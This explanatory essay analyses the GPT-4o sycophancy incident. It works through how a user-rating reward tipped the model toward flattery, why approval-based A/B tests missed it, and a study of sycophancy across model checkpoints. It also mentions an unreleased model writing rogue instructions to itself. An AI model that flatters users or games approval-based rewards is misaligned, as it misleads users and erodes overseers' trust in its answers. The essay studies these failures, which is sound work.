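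OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This fits preference data from Chatbot Arena, where users' votes often favoured agreement even when the user was wrong. OpenAI had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

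A new reward can weaken an old one without anyone changing the old one, because the model learns from the combined score. Let $\Delta$ be the score of a flattering answer minus the score of a candid one, and let $w$ be the weight on user ratings:

$$\Delta=(1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{primary}}+w\,\Delta_{\text{users}}$$

Suppose the flattering answer scores 1 point lower than the candid one on the primary reward and 2 points higher on user ratings. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.) If user ratings have weight $w$, the flattering answer's lead is $\Delta=3w-1$, so the candid answer scores higher as long as $w$ is less than a third. At $w=0.25$, the candid answer is ahead by 0.25 points. If some other change in the update, such as fresher data, adds 0.3 points to flattering answers, the flattering answer moves ahead by 0.05. With that other change alone and no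 weight on user ratings, the candid answer would have been 0.7 points ahead. Two changes can therefore each pass a separate test and still reverse the model's incentive when combined.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they mostly discussed its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

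The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward was based on. A model trained to earn approval should get good ratings even if its answers have not improved, and testing with more users would not have fixed this. Over-optimisation of a reward model can go unnoticed for the same reason.

Press reports suggest that OpenAI had stronger warnings than its own account describes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, before the update, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By that account,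 the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model and was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

The March emails also suggest that the update intensified a tendency ChatGPT already had. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested for a similar tendency in 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. They gave each model a short moral story with a verdict already filled in as its own answer, then had the user disagree or make a neutral remark. In most lines, the model already gave way to the user before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the chance of abandoning the verdict was 0.24 higher after disagreement than after a neutral remark, and this gap rose to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. Post-training then raised the tendency in some models and lowered it in others,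 typically by about 0.11 between the base and finished versions.

Post-training had a much clearer effect on which questions a model yielded on. For Tülu 3 8B, the checkpoint after preference training predicted most of the finished model's pattern, while a model trained differently from the same base predicted little of it. Two versions with the same average score can therefore fail on different questions. If this holds for ChatGPT, whose major updates each involve new post-training, test questions that exposed flattery in one version might miss it in the next. However, the study measured yielding on moral verdicts, and GPT-4o's flattery also included praise and emotional validation.

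OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with personality, honesty or reliability could now block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Some updates, it said, would go first to volunteers who would give direct feedback.

### A narrow reward and a broad one

The goblin references began with a reward for one optional personality, Nerdy, and probably spread through reused outputs to a model that never had that personality. The flattery came from a change in feedback that affected the model's default behaviour, so it reached all users at once, but this also made it easier to undo. Restoring the previous GPT-4o removed the update's effects in about a day, whereas retiring the Nerdy personality did not remove the goblin references already in GPT-5.5's training data. The goblin references were easier to trace because a program can count a word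 in millions of responses, while detecting flattery requires judging each response.

In both incidents, RL trained the model on its own text, but that can't be the whole explanation. Earlier versions of GPT-4o also went through RL without becoming so flattering, and the difference was the reward. Who wrote the text matters more in the later history of the goblin words, because a model trained on another model's responses can pick up habits that nobody meant to pass on.

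Both accounts describe effects in a product with hundreds of millions of users, which no laboratory experiment can reproduce, and OpenAI could inspect rewards and training data that outsiders never see. Future accounts may contain less about causes, since Pearl (2026), in *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’*, reports that OpenAI now aims to publish incidents sooner, whether or not it has fully explained or fixed them. In one of the first six incidents, an unreleased model summarised its work during long tasks, and in 27 cases the summary included what amounted to rogue instructions to itself.

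Neither account gives the size of each cause's effect. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the drop in goblin mentions after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. If former Nerdy users then got goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, the total should have fallen by about two-thirds. But retiring the personality removed a prompt from a model that had already finished training, so the drop doesn't measure the reward's contribution. To measure that, OpenAI would need to retrain GPT-5.4 without the Nerdy reward, and GPT-5.5 with the creature words removed from its SFT data. For GPT-4o, separating the effects of user ratings, memory and fresher data would take eight versions, one for each combination of the three. OpenAI tested the changes individually before combining them, but has published no flattery scores for those versions.
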